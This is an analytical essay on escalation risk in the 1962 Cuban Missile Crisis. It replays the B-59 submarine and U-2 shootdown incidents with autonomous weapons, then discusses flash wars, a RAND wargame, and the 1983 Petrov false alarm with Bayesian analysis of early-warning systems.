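The danger lasted minutes or hours for the U-2 pilots and the submariners, but in Cuba it lasted for weeks. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) dates the arrival of the first Soviet nuclear warheads to 4 October and their departure to 1 December. American intelligence never detected them in that time. At a conference in Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov put the number at 162, counting both warheads for the missiles that could reach the United States and tactical warheads for the battlefield.

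Early in the crisis, some members of the ExComm urged Kennedy to invade because they wrongly believed that the warheads had not yet arrived. They also underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba. DeLanzo recounts that the CIA estimated 10,000 troops, when there were up to four times as many. In terms of Ellsberg's critical risk, they were underestimating B, the loss from striking first, which made an attack look better than it was without any change in how much they feared the Soviet Union.

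Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, later said that an invasion force "almost surely" would have met nuclear fire. Nikolai Leonov, a senior KGB officer who dealt with Cuba, found it inconceivable that the Soviet commander would have left his tactical weapons unused. DeLanzo goes further and treats nuclear war as certain if Kennedy had taken the chiefs' advice.

That certainty isn't justified. Radchenko concludes that Pliyev probably never had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The argument that he did rests on instructions dated 8 September that would have let him respond to an American landing, but nobody signed or sent them. On 22 October, as far as the incomplete Soviet evidence shows, the Kremlin explicitly forbade him to use any nuclear weapon on the island.

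But the Kremlin's ban does not fully settle what would have happened. Moscow felt it necessary to repeat the ban, which Radchenko attributes to the lack of set procedures for an unfamiliar operation. A general who sees his troops losing might disobey, and one such decision would be enough to start a nuclear exchange. Kennedy's choice of a blockade kept the question from arising, and he made it without knowing that the warheads were there.

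### What made the crisis unstable

These incidents could become dangerous even if nobody wanted a war, because the people closest to the weapons often could not wait for orders. Submarines had poor radio contact with headquarters and had to surface to charge their batteries. An air-defence crew that waited for Moscow's permission might lose its target. In both cases, Moscow had to either let lower-ranking officers act on their own or accept that the weapon might be useless, which is the always/never problem in practice. Moscow leaned towards "never" for the warheads on the island, at least from 22 October, but it is not known how strictly it applied the same principle to the torpedoes at sea.

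When communications fail, the person with the weapon also lacks the evidence that might calm him. According to Arkhipov, the submarine crews followed the crisis through intermittent snatches of American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense, but learned only when they got home that it had been on the verge of war. An admiral then told them that nobody had expected them back alive. Their ignorance might have kept them calmer than the politicians. But it also meant that Savitsky had no other evidence to weigh against the explosions when he wondered whether the war had begun. His estimate of p, the probability of an enemy attack, could rise to almost one while Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a settlement.

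The depth charges show how an action that makes sense to one side can frighten the other. The Americans used them to identify a submarine without sinking it. If Savitsky had taken them for an attack and fired on the *Randolph*, the escalation would have been inadvertent if his orders allowed the launch and accidental if they did not.

Routine activity caused similar problems elsewhere. The air-sampling flight was routine, and so was a missile test from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which DeLanzo says the base carried out without contacting the Pentagon. But a Soviet officer watching a launch on radar would not be able to tell that it had been scheduled before the crisis.

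The American bomber and missile command also raised its alert to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for imminent nuclear war. DeLanzo says its commander did this without telling the president. In the more usual account, the Joint Chiefs had approved the alert, and the commander acted on his own only in announcing it over an unencrypted channel, where the Soviet Union could hear it. If so, he sent a signal that the president had not chosen to send.

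American leaders concluded that they should control their forces more tightly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987) describes how Washington demanded more central control over fleets and field commanders the closer a crisis came to nuclear use. Tighter control helps prevent a test launch or a badly timed patrol. It would not have helped with the signalling charges, because Kennedy already knew about them and the problem was that a Soviet submarine had not received the message about them.

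### What slowed it down

Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing a response. The first options included an air strike and an invasion, and he had good reason to distrust them. In April 1961 he had followed his generals' advice on the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which failed badly. The delay let him settle on a blockade, which could fail without killing anyone and left Khrushchev to decide how to respond.

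Private channels let each side offer things it could not concede in public. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, counts communication between leaders, especially in private, among the main lessons of the crisis. Kennedy, for example, thought the Jupiter deal would look to his allies and voters like a surrender, but Khrushchev could accept it without announcing it. Official messages were also so slow that the two governments, alarmed by the delays, set up a direct hotline the following year.

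Both leaders also declined chances to retaliate. Kennedy wanted "to give our adversary room to move", as quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, and he held to this after Anderson's death. Khrushchev was horrified when Castro raised the possibility of a nuclear strike on the United States. Radchenko connects this caution with experience. Both men had lived through the Second World War, in which Khrushchev lost a son, and Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the miscalculations that led to the First World War. Radchenko admits that nobody can calculate how much this reduced the danger. Different leaders with the same telephones and the same six days might have behaved differently.

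But the people at sea and in the air did not have as much time as their leaders. While the ExComm was discussing letters to Moscow, Savitsky had perhaps minutes to work out whether a plane was shooting at him. When he held back, it was because he or the officers beside him had second thoughts, which no diplomat could have supplied. Leys wonders what a weapon would have done in their place. Answering that requires a separate look at how such a weapon decides.

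### How close was it?

Historians have argued for decades over whether the world avoided nuclear war by luck or by judgement. In *Defensive, Not Aggressive*, a review of two recent books, Cockburn (2021) reports that Plokhy thinks "the narrowest of flukes" prevented it, and that this view is close to the consensus. Sherwin also stresses luck. By contrast, Voorhees argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* that much of the leaders' threatening language was posturing and that neither intended to start a nuclear war.

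Although Sherwin and Voorhees are on opposite sides of this division, Sherwin helped Voorhees find a publisher, according to History News Network's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020).

Part of the disagreement arises because people are asking about different dangers. Voorhees may well be right about Kennedy and Khrushchev, but good intentions in Moscow can't stop a captain from firing a torpedo without asking, which is why the details of B-59 matter so much to his case. Even good evidence that a captain ordered his torpedo readied would not show that the world nearly ended, because several more things had to go wrong first.

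Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of Savitsky firing, a 50% chance that the United States would then answer with nuclear weapons, and a 20% chance that the exchange would then grow into all-out war. The chance of all-out war by this route would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. Historians could describe the same afternoon as terrifying or fairly safe, depending on whether they focused on the 10% or the 1%. Nobody has good evidence for any of the three assumed probabilities, and Radchenko thinks it is impossible to put a figure on something that did not happen.

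The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence of how likely the crisis was to end in nuclear war. Suppose one theory puts that chance at one in three and another puts it at one in a thousand. Peace had a probability of about 67% under the first theory and 99.9% under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after seeing peace, favour the second by only about 60 to 40.

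The incidents are better evidence than the outcome. A single case is enough to show that two cautious leaders can lose control of some of their forces, but the incidents do not show how often this happens. They are not independent trials, because most of them occurred on the same day, under the same alert, among people who already expected an attack. Each also includes whatever prevented disaster, whether that was something a navy might be able to rely on again, such as an officer who can recognise a signal, or an accident, such as a blocked stairway.

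A small risk also becomes less reassuring the more often people run it. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, works through the arithmetic for an event with a fixed chance of happening each year. At one in 10,000 a year, the risk over a century is about 1%. At one in 100 a year, it is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), because the world has to avoid the event in every one of the hundred years. If "exceedingly small" means the first rate, the optimists have a strong case. But many people would also call a 1% annual chance small, and we can't tell from the record of October 1962 which rate is nearer the truth.

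## The 1962 crisis replayed with autonomous weapons

Leys asks what an autonomous weapon would have done in place of the officers aboard B-59. The answer depends on the weapon's instructions. In this exercise, an autonomous system controls the submarine's weapons, including the nuclear torpedo, and cannot contact Moscow. Its designers could program it to fire in self-defence once it calculates that an attack is likely enough. They could program it to hold fire until something hits the submarine. Or they could give it far better sensors than any navy had in 1962 and program it to hold fire unless those sensors confirm an attack. The same three rules can then be applied to the missile battery that shot down Major Anderson's U-2. The exercise assumes that the software follows its rule exactly, which favours the autonomous system.

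### The submarine

On the self-defence setting, B-59 might well have fired. The American notice explaining the signalling charges had never reached the captains, so presumably nobody could have loaded it into the software. A program trained on recordings of real depth charges would have had no category for harmless ones. Its estimate of p, the probability of an enemy attack, could have passed the firing threshold within the first few blasts. By Orlov's account, Savitsky lost his temper only after hours of blasts, and then he talked to two other officers. A program would allow time for such a consultation only if someone had written that delay into it.

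Designers would also set the threshold long before the crisis. It equals B/A, where B is the loss from firing first and A is the loss from being attacked first. Suppose the submarine and its crew are valued at 100, with the vessel accounting for 20. If the system fires first, the surviving American ships still have a 60% chance of sinking the submarine. Then A is 100, B is 60, and the system fires once p passes 0.6.

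Taking the crew off lowers A to 20, but it also lowers B to 12, so the threshold stays at 0.6 and the empty submarine fires just as readily. Removing the crew matters only if the designers count the harm of starting a nuclear exchange, which doesn't shrink when the crew leaves. If that harm is 30, the threshold is 0.9 with a crew (90/100) and 2.1 without one (42/20). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the empty submarine never fires first. A government thinking about its cities would set the harm far above 30, and then the crewed submarine would never fire first either.

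If the system is instructed to hold fire until hit, its decision no longer depends on p. The practice charges did not hole the hull, and the American plane fired past the submarine, so under this instruction the system would not have launched at any point on 27 October. If the captains' own orders did require a holed hull, the system would follow the same rule they were given, without the risk of a captain breaking it in anger.

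This restraint could make the weapon fail the "always" half of the always/never problem, because in a real attack the first hit might sink the submarine before the torpedo left its tube. Somebody also has to define a hit, and under a careless definition one stray cannon shell in the conning tower would count.

Better sensors would have lowered p from near one. They might have measured how small the charges were and tracked the shells closely enough to show that the plane was missing on purpose, which Savitsky could not see because the searchlights were blinding him. But the meaning of the charges was a convention that nobody had passed on, and sensors could not have detected it. The system might have registered that the explosions were weak without identifying the reason. Better sensors also raise p when an attack is real, so they make escalation less likely only when there is no attack,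 as was the case that afternoon.

### The missile battery

The two Soviet generals in Cuba knew that they were shooting at a spy plane, and they expected an attack to follow it. Whether a battery on the self-defence setting would have fired therefore depends on how its designers defined defence. Leys uses the *Caroline* standard, a nineteenth-century legal test under which the need to act must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate. A lone, unarmed spy plane doesn't meet that test, so a battery programmed to apply it would not have fired on Anderson, while one programmed with the generals' broader idea of defence would have. The latter might also have fired at any earlier spy plane within range, perhaps before the two governments had begun to bargain.

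If the battery had held fire until it was hit, Anderson would have survived, because his plane was unarmed. But the battery protected the missile sites and the troops around them, and the first bombs of an American air strike might have destroyed it. The loss from waiting, A, was therefore much larger for the Soviet side than in a fight over an empty submarine.

The rule would have affected American calculations too. Planners who knew that Soviet batteries would not shoot first could have expected to lose fewer aircraft in a surprise attack, which would have lowered the American B and made the attack more tempting. They would also have seen Soviet forces as less threatening, which would have lowered the American p. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger, and keeping the rule secret would have removed both.

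Better sensors would have changed little. They would have confirmed that the aircraft was a single unarmed U-2, which the generals' rule treated as a reason to shoot, though a strict rule would have treated it as a reason to hold fire. The generals feared an attack because of the wider crisis, which radar doesn't measure.

If a machine had fired on its own, the aftermath might have gone better. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the shootdown was a deliberate move by Khrushchev. Leys suggests that leaders who want a way out of a crisis may prefer to blame a technical fault. He compares this with President Trump's suggestion in 2019 that a rogue Iranian commander had shot down an American drone by mistake. Khrushchev could truthfully have told Kennedy that the machine was to blame. But a government that fired on purpose could make the same claim, so the excuse works best on a leader who already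 wants to believe it.

### Four dangers and some proposed rules

The submarine's error on the self-defence setting is a false positive, the first of four dangers Leys sees in bringing autonomous weapons into a crisis. He gives the example of an American warning system that mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch in the mid-1950s, a report that somebody doubted. Leys worries that a sailor facing more missiles than any person could handle will have to trust the computer, and that military training will encourage sailors to do so.

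The second danger is deception, in which an enemy or an outsider deliberately causes the false positive. The Israeli Harpy drone searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. Leys imagines the Palestinian group Hamas putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school so that a Harpy would fire the first shot there. A third party who wanted a war in 1962 could have used a few grenades to try something similar on an automated B-59.

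The third danger, interacting algorithms, is harder to guard against because each algorithm may work as its owner intended. Leys points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against a predecessor trained on human games, using strategies new to expert players. He infers that the training that makes a weapon perform best may also make its actions hard for soldiers to interpret, and even harder for an opposing machine.

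The last of the four is fragmented command. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. Something similar could happen today with a weapon like the CAPTOR, a naval mine that detects submarines and releases a torpedo at them. If such a weapon lost communication before a ceasefire, it could attack a warship afterwards and wreck the peace talks. The captain of B-59 had the reverse problem, since he feared that a war had begun when it had not.

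Leys proposes that swarms, which are groups of networked drones that coordinate with one another, should take the first hit before firing back. In his example, a swarm patrolling a disputed border detects that a missile battery's radar has locked onto it and calculates that the missile will destroy 5% to 10% of its drones. The drones may dodge, but they may not fire on the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. The rule exempts attacks that threaten human life. B-59 had a crew, so the exemption would have applied, and the rule would not have restrained the weapon in Leys's own opening example.

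Leys's next proposal, a "*jus ad bellum* switch", fits the submarine better. Named after the law on when states may go to war, it is a simple radio link that signals to a weapon whether hostilities are under way. Very low frequency radio carries little information, but it could carry this signal. A reliable "no war" message from Moscow would have settled Savitsky's fear that war had begun. But the message would have had to reach a submarine that was out of contact, and the Soviet navy would have had to stop an enemy from forging it. Leys acknowledges the forgery problem and compares it with the existing problem of sending launch orders securely to missile submarines.

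He would also give weapons an automatic timer. If a weapon went, say, 72 hours without confirmation that the fighting was continuing, it would return to a defensive posture. The timer could prevent a modern Battle of New Orleans. It wouldn't have helped in October 1962, because the danger on B-59 was what the submarine might do in its own defence.

The remaining proposal, the "orange box", works like an aircraft's flight recorder. Before firing, the weapon would send its sensor data and a record of its decision to a friendly system. Investigators could then discover the decoy radar on the school roof. A Harpy that keeps its data on board destroys that evidence when it destroys itself. In the Cuban case, Washington might have learned from the record that no order had come from Moscow, if Kennedy trusted Soviet data.

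Leys claims that autonomous weapons under good rules could make unintended escalation less likely than it is now. The replay gives this some support, since holding fire until hit would have avoided both the launch that Savitsky considered and the shot that killed Anderson. The claim is weakest on enforcement. Leys relies mainly on states' self-interest, and grants that outside condemnation will have little effect on a state that truly thinks breaking the rules serves it. A government that expects an attack within hours is most likely to think so, and it can change the weapons' setting to let them fire first.

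### Speed

Horowitz made an influential version of the case for worry in *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a research centre's notice of his talk, names faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices as two features of autonomous weapons that he uses to study deterrence. A system can have one without the other. The submarine that waits for a hit operates without human control but under no time pressure, while a crewed destroyer with an automatic alarm has a human decision-maker with very little time.

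Speed in a conventional war could also affect nuclear forces that contain no AI. In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes leaders who fear losing so quickly that they will have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. They might then adopt pre-delegation, or launch on warning (firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has landed). Time pressure also pushes people towards fast, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. NTI's *Risky Business* records Horowitz's point that a country fighting at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

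He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and countries already plan for quick conventional defeats. Those plans are less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, because an attack on one may disable the other. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, similarly argues that machine speed and automation bias could cause unintended escalation, but that autonomy "used properly" could reduce accidents and give leaders more time.

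Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are more pessimistic. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, an international relations scholar, both belonged to a group that campaigns for robot arms control. They imagine a severe crisis in which two swarms operate close together. A swarm that waits to confirm an attack may lose the chance to respond, so its software has to react to signs of one within a split second. The sign could be sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction. Neither side can test the encounter beforehand, because that would require the enemy's software. Soviet commanders in 1962 had roughly an hour to work out what Maultsby's stray U-2 was doing, while commanders in this scenario would have less than a minute.

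Altmann and Sauer also think that swarms make deliberate attacks more attractive. An attacker risks no pilots, spends less, and can strike from many directions at once. They accept that a low price does not by itself make a weapon more likely to be used, and their argument depends on these advantages in combination. In the strike-first model, a swarm that can overwhelm a defence lowers B for the side that attacks and raises A for the side that waits. If both sides have such swarms, both thresholds fall.

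A small drone carrying only a few hundred grams of explosive could damage an antenna or a sensor belonging to a nuclear force. The possibility of such an attack raises each side's p, even if nobody expects the attack to disarm a nuclear state. Altmann and Sauer limit the escalation argument to rivals who both have autonomous weapons, so it has little bearing on a great power fighting an opponent without them.

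### What the stock market has to do with it

A "flash war" is a conflict that escalates through the interaction of machines before people can intervene. A related idea is a war that moves too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that people might struggle to contain or end such a war.

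No flash war has happened, so the evidence comes from commerce. In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. This can happen if one program always matches its rival's price and the other always asks 25% more. Each rule could make sense for its owner, but together they raise the price by 25% every round, and after 60 rounds a $35 book costs more than $22 million. In the real case, as Altmann and Sauer note, one of the sellers eventually stepped in, and nobody had bought the book.

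The better-known case is the crash on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than any person can follow, played an essential part. Competing programs drove prices down, and the Dow Jones index lost about 10% within minutes, according to Leys. Circuit breakers, rules that the market's overseers had set in advance, then suspended high-speed trading and kept the fall from causing further falls. The authorities later improved these rules, but Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that small crashes and interventions still occurred daily.

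The crash shows that programs can interact badly at speed even when nobody wants the result. It is weaker evidence of how often weapons would do so. Trading programs interact constantly and receive the same prices, while opposing swarms might meet rarely and have poor information about each other. That could mean fewer chances for a spiral to start, but also far less experience of how one develops.

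The comparison with war is weakest on the pause. An exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its systems, so a trader who stops does not have to worry that a rival is still trading. As Altmann and Sauer point out, states have no authority above them that could enforce such a pause. A country that halts its swarm while its rival's keeps fighting may lose it.

Keeping swarms far apart could help by allowing time to find out whether a movement is hostile. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit or prevent encounters between swarms, but they doubt that states with the technology would give up so much military capability. A country could also build a delay into its own weapons, as in Leys's rule on absorbing the first blow. It can do this without anyone else's consent, and it gives up little when the only loss is a few drones.

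A nuclear ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber takes hours, and during the Cold War people used that time to check false alarms. Faster software does not shorten these flight times. A state whose forces can survive a first strike gains little by retaliating before the warheads land, and by waiting it avoids retaliating against an attack that never happened. A flash war is therefore more likely where weapons are already close to their targets or travel as data, as in a cyberattack. It could still lead to nuclear war if it damaged warning systems or command links and the other side mistook the damage for the start of a first strike.

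### A wargame with thinking machines

In 2020 RAND, an American non-profit research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues reported on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. They studied conventional crises and conflicts, and the players could set their systems to different degrees of autonomy.

The players used those settings to signal resolve, much as the leader in Schelling's example switches on the box with the roulette wheel. But an opponent can't see a software setting, so a player has to announce it and could be bluffing. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

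The RAND team concluded from this that widespread autonomy could make crises less stable, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. The team also thought crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Schelling's old argument that soldiers stationed in an enemy's path deter because their deaths would make it very hard for their government to back down. Still, the team thought that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment.

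The team had good reason to call its report exploratory and ask for more games. If machine speed caused escalation in only one game out of five, a single game would still have a 20% chance of showing it. To attribute escalation to machine speed with any confidence, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times, with and without the autonomous systems. Wargame players also know that nobody will die, and simulated machines behave as the game's designers assume real ones would. The result shows that experienced people can imagine a plausible path to inadvertent escalation, which is useful to planners but is almost no evidence of how likely that path is.

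### Whether restraint needs a human

Advocates of autonomous weapons are more hopeful about removing the crew. They argue that a machine has no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so it could delay returning fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Sauer (2016) reports this argument in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, though he favours a ban. Later experiments on how people respond to the loss of a drone are relevant to whether governments would show similar restraint.

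The argument is right about Savitsky, whose fear for his submarine and crew was a large part of the danger. But an uncrewed weapon may still protect something its owners value. The battery in Cuba guarded missiles that Moscow valued, and replacing its crew with a computer would not have made those missiles expendable. Altmann and Sauer's swarms are also uncrewed, and their owners may still want to use them before the enemy destroys them. Uncrewed weapons can wait to fire when their owners could accept losing both the weapons and whatever they protect.

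Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, puts more weight on human judgement. In Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he focuses on Kennedy's own decision rather than on the submarine or the battery. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. Under American doctrine, the Western Hemisphere was closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could prove that the warheads were absent. An AI system trained on that thinking could have treated an early attack on the missiles as the cautious choice. Kennedy, who had seen combat and remembered the Bay of Pigs, chose not to attack. O'Hanlon finds similar restraint in two episodes of 1983. He concludes that no machine should have the power to start a nuclear war, and that this ban should cover conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons.

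This is a good reason not to hand the decision to a system trained on the majority opinion of October 1962, but a weaker reason to trust people in general, since the majority and the two generals who had Anderson's plane shot down were also people. No crisis since 1945 has ended in a nuclear exchange, so people stopped short of one in every case O'Hanlon could have picked. He acknowledges that a very good AI might also have advised restraint, perhaps better than some humans, and that AI can serve as a check on human thinking.

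James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, doubts that even an advisory role is safe. He argues that decision-support systems will be destabilising because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

The B-59 incident can also be replayed with the officers in charge and the software only advising them. If the software had reported that the plane was firing past the submarine, it would have given Savitsky the same information that Arkhipov did, but sooner. If it had reported a 90% chance that the submarine was under attack, Arkhipov would have had to calm a captain whose fear was supported by the software's estimate.

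## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and automated warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow. A computer reported an American nuclear attack with the highest confidence, and the screens showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command, correctly judged the report to be false.

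The false alarm came from Oko, a set of nine satellites that took turns watching American missile fields for the hot gas of a launch. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, the Soviet Union wanted the satellites because its ground radars could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon, which left leaders at most 15 minutes to decide how to respond. The satellites might extend that to 30 minutes. The military had brought them into its command system only in 1983.

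Sunlight likely caused the error. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But high clouds lie above much of that atmosphere, and near the equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. Clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and the computer could have counted new launches as different clouds caught the light. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to assign a satellite in a different kind of orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle.

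### What Petrov knew

Petrov gave his own account thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The computer rated the first alert's reliability as "highest", and after the fifth alert the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His instructions required him to rely on the computer.

Petrov doubted the alert because he expected any American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Operators who watched the missile fields by other means had seen nothing, although the rules treated them as a support service. The alert also seemed too clear to him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure that one could pass them all in those conditions. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and relaxed only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Looking back, he put the odds that the alert was real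 at 50-50.

Petrov also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that a colleague in his place would have raised the alarm, though nobody can test that second claim. His superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed that investigators wanted a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service.

### How near a launch was

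In popular accounts, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The BBC says Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if he had confirmed the attack, and Horowitz writes that war could easily have resulted.

Soviet procedure makes this doubtful. The Soviet Union had designed its forces mainly to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was working towards being able to launch during an attack, but even that option required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. Several command centers stood between Petrov and a decision, and the General Staff may have received the alarm automatically, since officers seem to have been phoning him for more information. According to Chatham House, the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command for a launch order without giving one.

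A preliminary command would still have been dangerous. Earlier that month the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. They would have been preparing to launch while believing that missiles were on the way. But about 15 minutes before the expected impact, radars could have independently shown whether there were any warheads. Forden and colleagues describe launch authority at the time as unclear, so nobody can say exactly how many further mistakes a war would have required, though it would have been more than one.

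### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had the opposite kind of error in November 1979, when a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that the tape simulated a large Soviet strike, and the computer sent the simulated attack to command posts across the nuclear forces. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

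Petrov's rule about five missiles would not have helped here, because the tape showed a full-scale attack. Other sensors revealed the error. The radar sites detected no missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the satellites had not confirmed any after six minutes. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

In March 1980, Soviet test launches briefly seemed to threaten Alaska and Oregon, until trackers saw the missiles come down in Kamchatka. On 3 June, false data set off an emergency conference, and almost identical data appeared three days later. Some bomber crews started their engines the second time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that the secretary of defense told President Carter to expect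 more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

The safeguards worked each time, but the check in 1979 took six minutes, and a warning can leave less time than that. Another false alarm indicated a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, the White House aide William Odom recalls wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

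### How often an alarm is right

How much to trust an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as how good the sensors are. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and that the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000, or about once every three years. Over 10 million nights, the system would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would signal a real attack.

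Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

chance of attack given an alarm = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on the prior, which is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds.

| Prior chance of attack | False-alarm rate | Real alarms in 10 million nights | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
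|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | about 10,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | about 1,000 | about 91% |

Even if the system gave a tenth as many false alarms, an alarm in quiet times would still be false ten times out of eleven. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change the figures. A crisis changes them more than either improvement because it raises the prior probability of attack, so the same alarm goes from almost certainly false to as likely true as not. Sensors can't measure this prior, so people have to make a political judgement about it when they are most afraid. If a leader's critical risk in Ellsberg's model were 0.40, a 9% chance that the alarm was real would be a reason to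 wait, and a 50% chance would be a reason to strike.

A more accurate warning system can also be more dangerous if people trust it too much. It makes the world safer only if trust grows more slowly than accuracy. If engineers cut false alarms by a factor of ten but leaders became 20 times as likely to act on any alarm, the expected number of mistaken attacks would double.

The same alignment of sun and satellite probably caused all five of Petrov's alerts, so they should not be counted as independent evidence. At these error rates, one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (0.99/0.001). A program that treated the five alerts as independent would multiply by 990 five times and calculate that an attack was practically certain. A different type of sensor would add much more information than repeated alerts from the same one. If a radar with the same error rates but different causes of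 error detected nothing, the probability of an attack in the crisis case would fall from 50% to about 1%.

### What machine learning would change

A machine-learning successor to Oko could train on real missile tests and space launches, but engineers would have to simulate a large nuclear attack, and a simulation includes only what its designers thought of. Oko's designers evidently did not foresee mirror-like clouds at the equinox, so they would probably have left them out of a simulation too. By 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena. Engineers could use these records to train a program to reject familiar false alarms, but that would not prepare it for unfamiliar ones.

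A learned rule is also harder to question. Petrov could wonder how a target had passed 28 or 29 separate checks. Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an advanced model stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers, and people generally can't work out from them why the model reached a conclusion. An officer could see the model's confidence but would struggle to find the weak step in its reasoning.

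Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the data that a real attack would. Someone had to look outside the data to recognize the error. This is right about software that receives only what the NORAD computer received. But the tape did not change what the radars and satellites were detecting, and those readings revealed the error. Software with a direct feed from each site might have detected the discrepancy within seconds. Which data sources the AI is connected to may therefore matter as much as how capable it is.

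Deception is a more serious problem for a learning system than random error. Horowitz warns that an adversary or a third party might hack a warning algorithm or spoof it with false signals. Shanahan adds that an enemy could use faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to manipulate the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war. The false-alarm rates in the example assume that errors are random, but a deceiver would choose when to act, and the best time is a crisis, when the prior probability of an attack is already high and people are ready to believe the worst.

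Automation bias would weaken the remaining human check. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without one. People with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The experiments show that software can make people worse at a task even when it only gives advice, but they did not involve nuclear warning, so they can't show how a trained watch officer would behave.

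Horowitz expects this bias to be strongest while a technology is new and people think it works better than it does. A "trust gap" may follow, in which people still distrust a system because of past accidents, although it has since improved. With experience, trust should come to match performance. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were overconfident in it, which is a reason to train warning crews thoroughly. A small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, because a slightly suspicious officer is more likely to look for a second source.

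Petrov's case complicates both sides of the argument over automation. He was right to overrule the machine, but his instructions told him not to, and by his own account most officers would have obeyed them. Keeping a person at the console provides little of the safeguard Petrov did if the military trains that person to trust the screen.

### Could better warning buy time?

Horowitz also gives the case for automated warning. Faster detection might give leaders more time, sparing them a hasty decision on a false warning. Militaries want systems that work, so they have strong reasons to test warning software thoroughly and keep people involved. Human crews also make mistakes, as the technician with the tape did.

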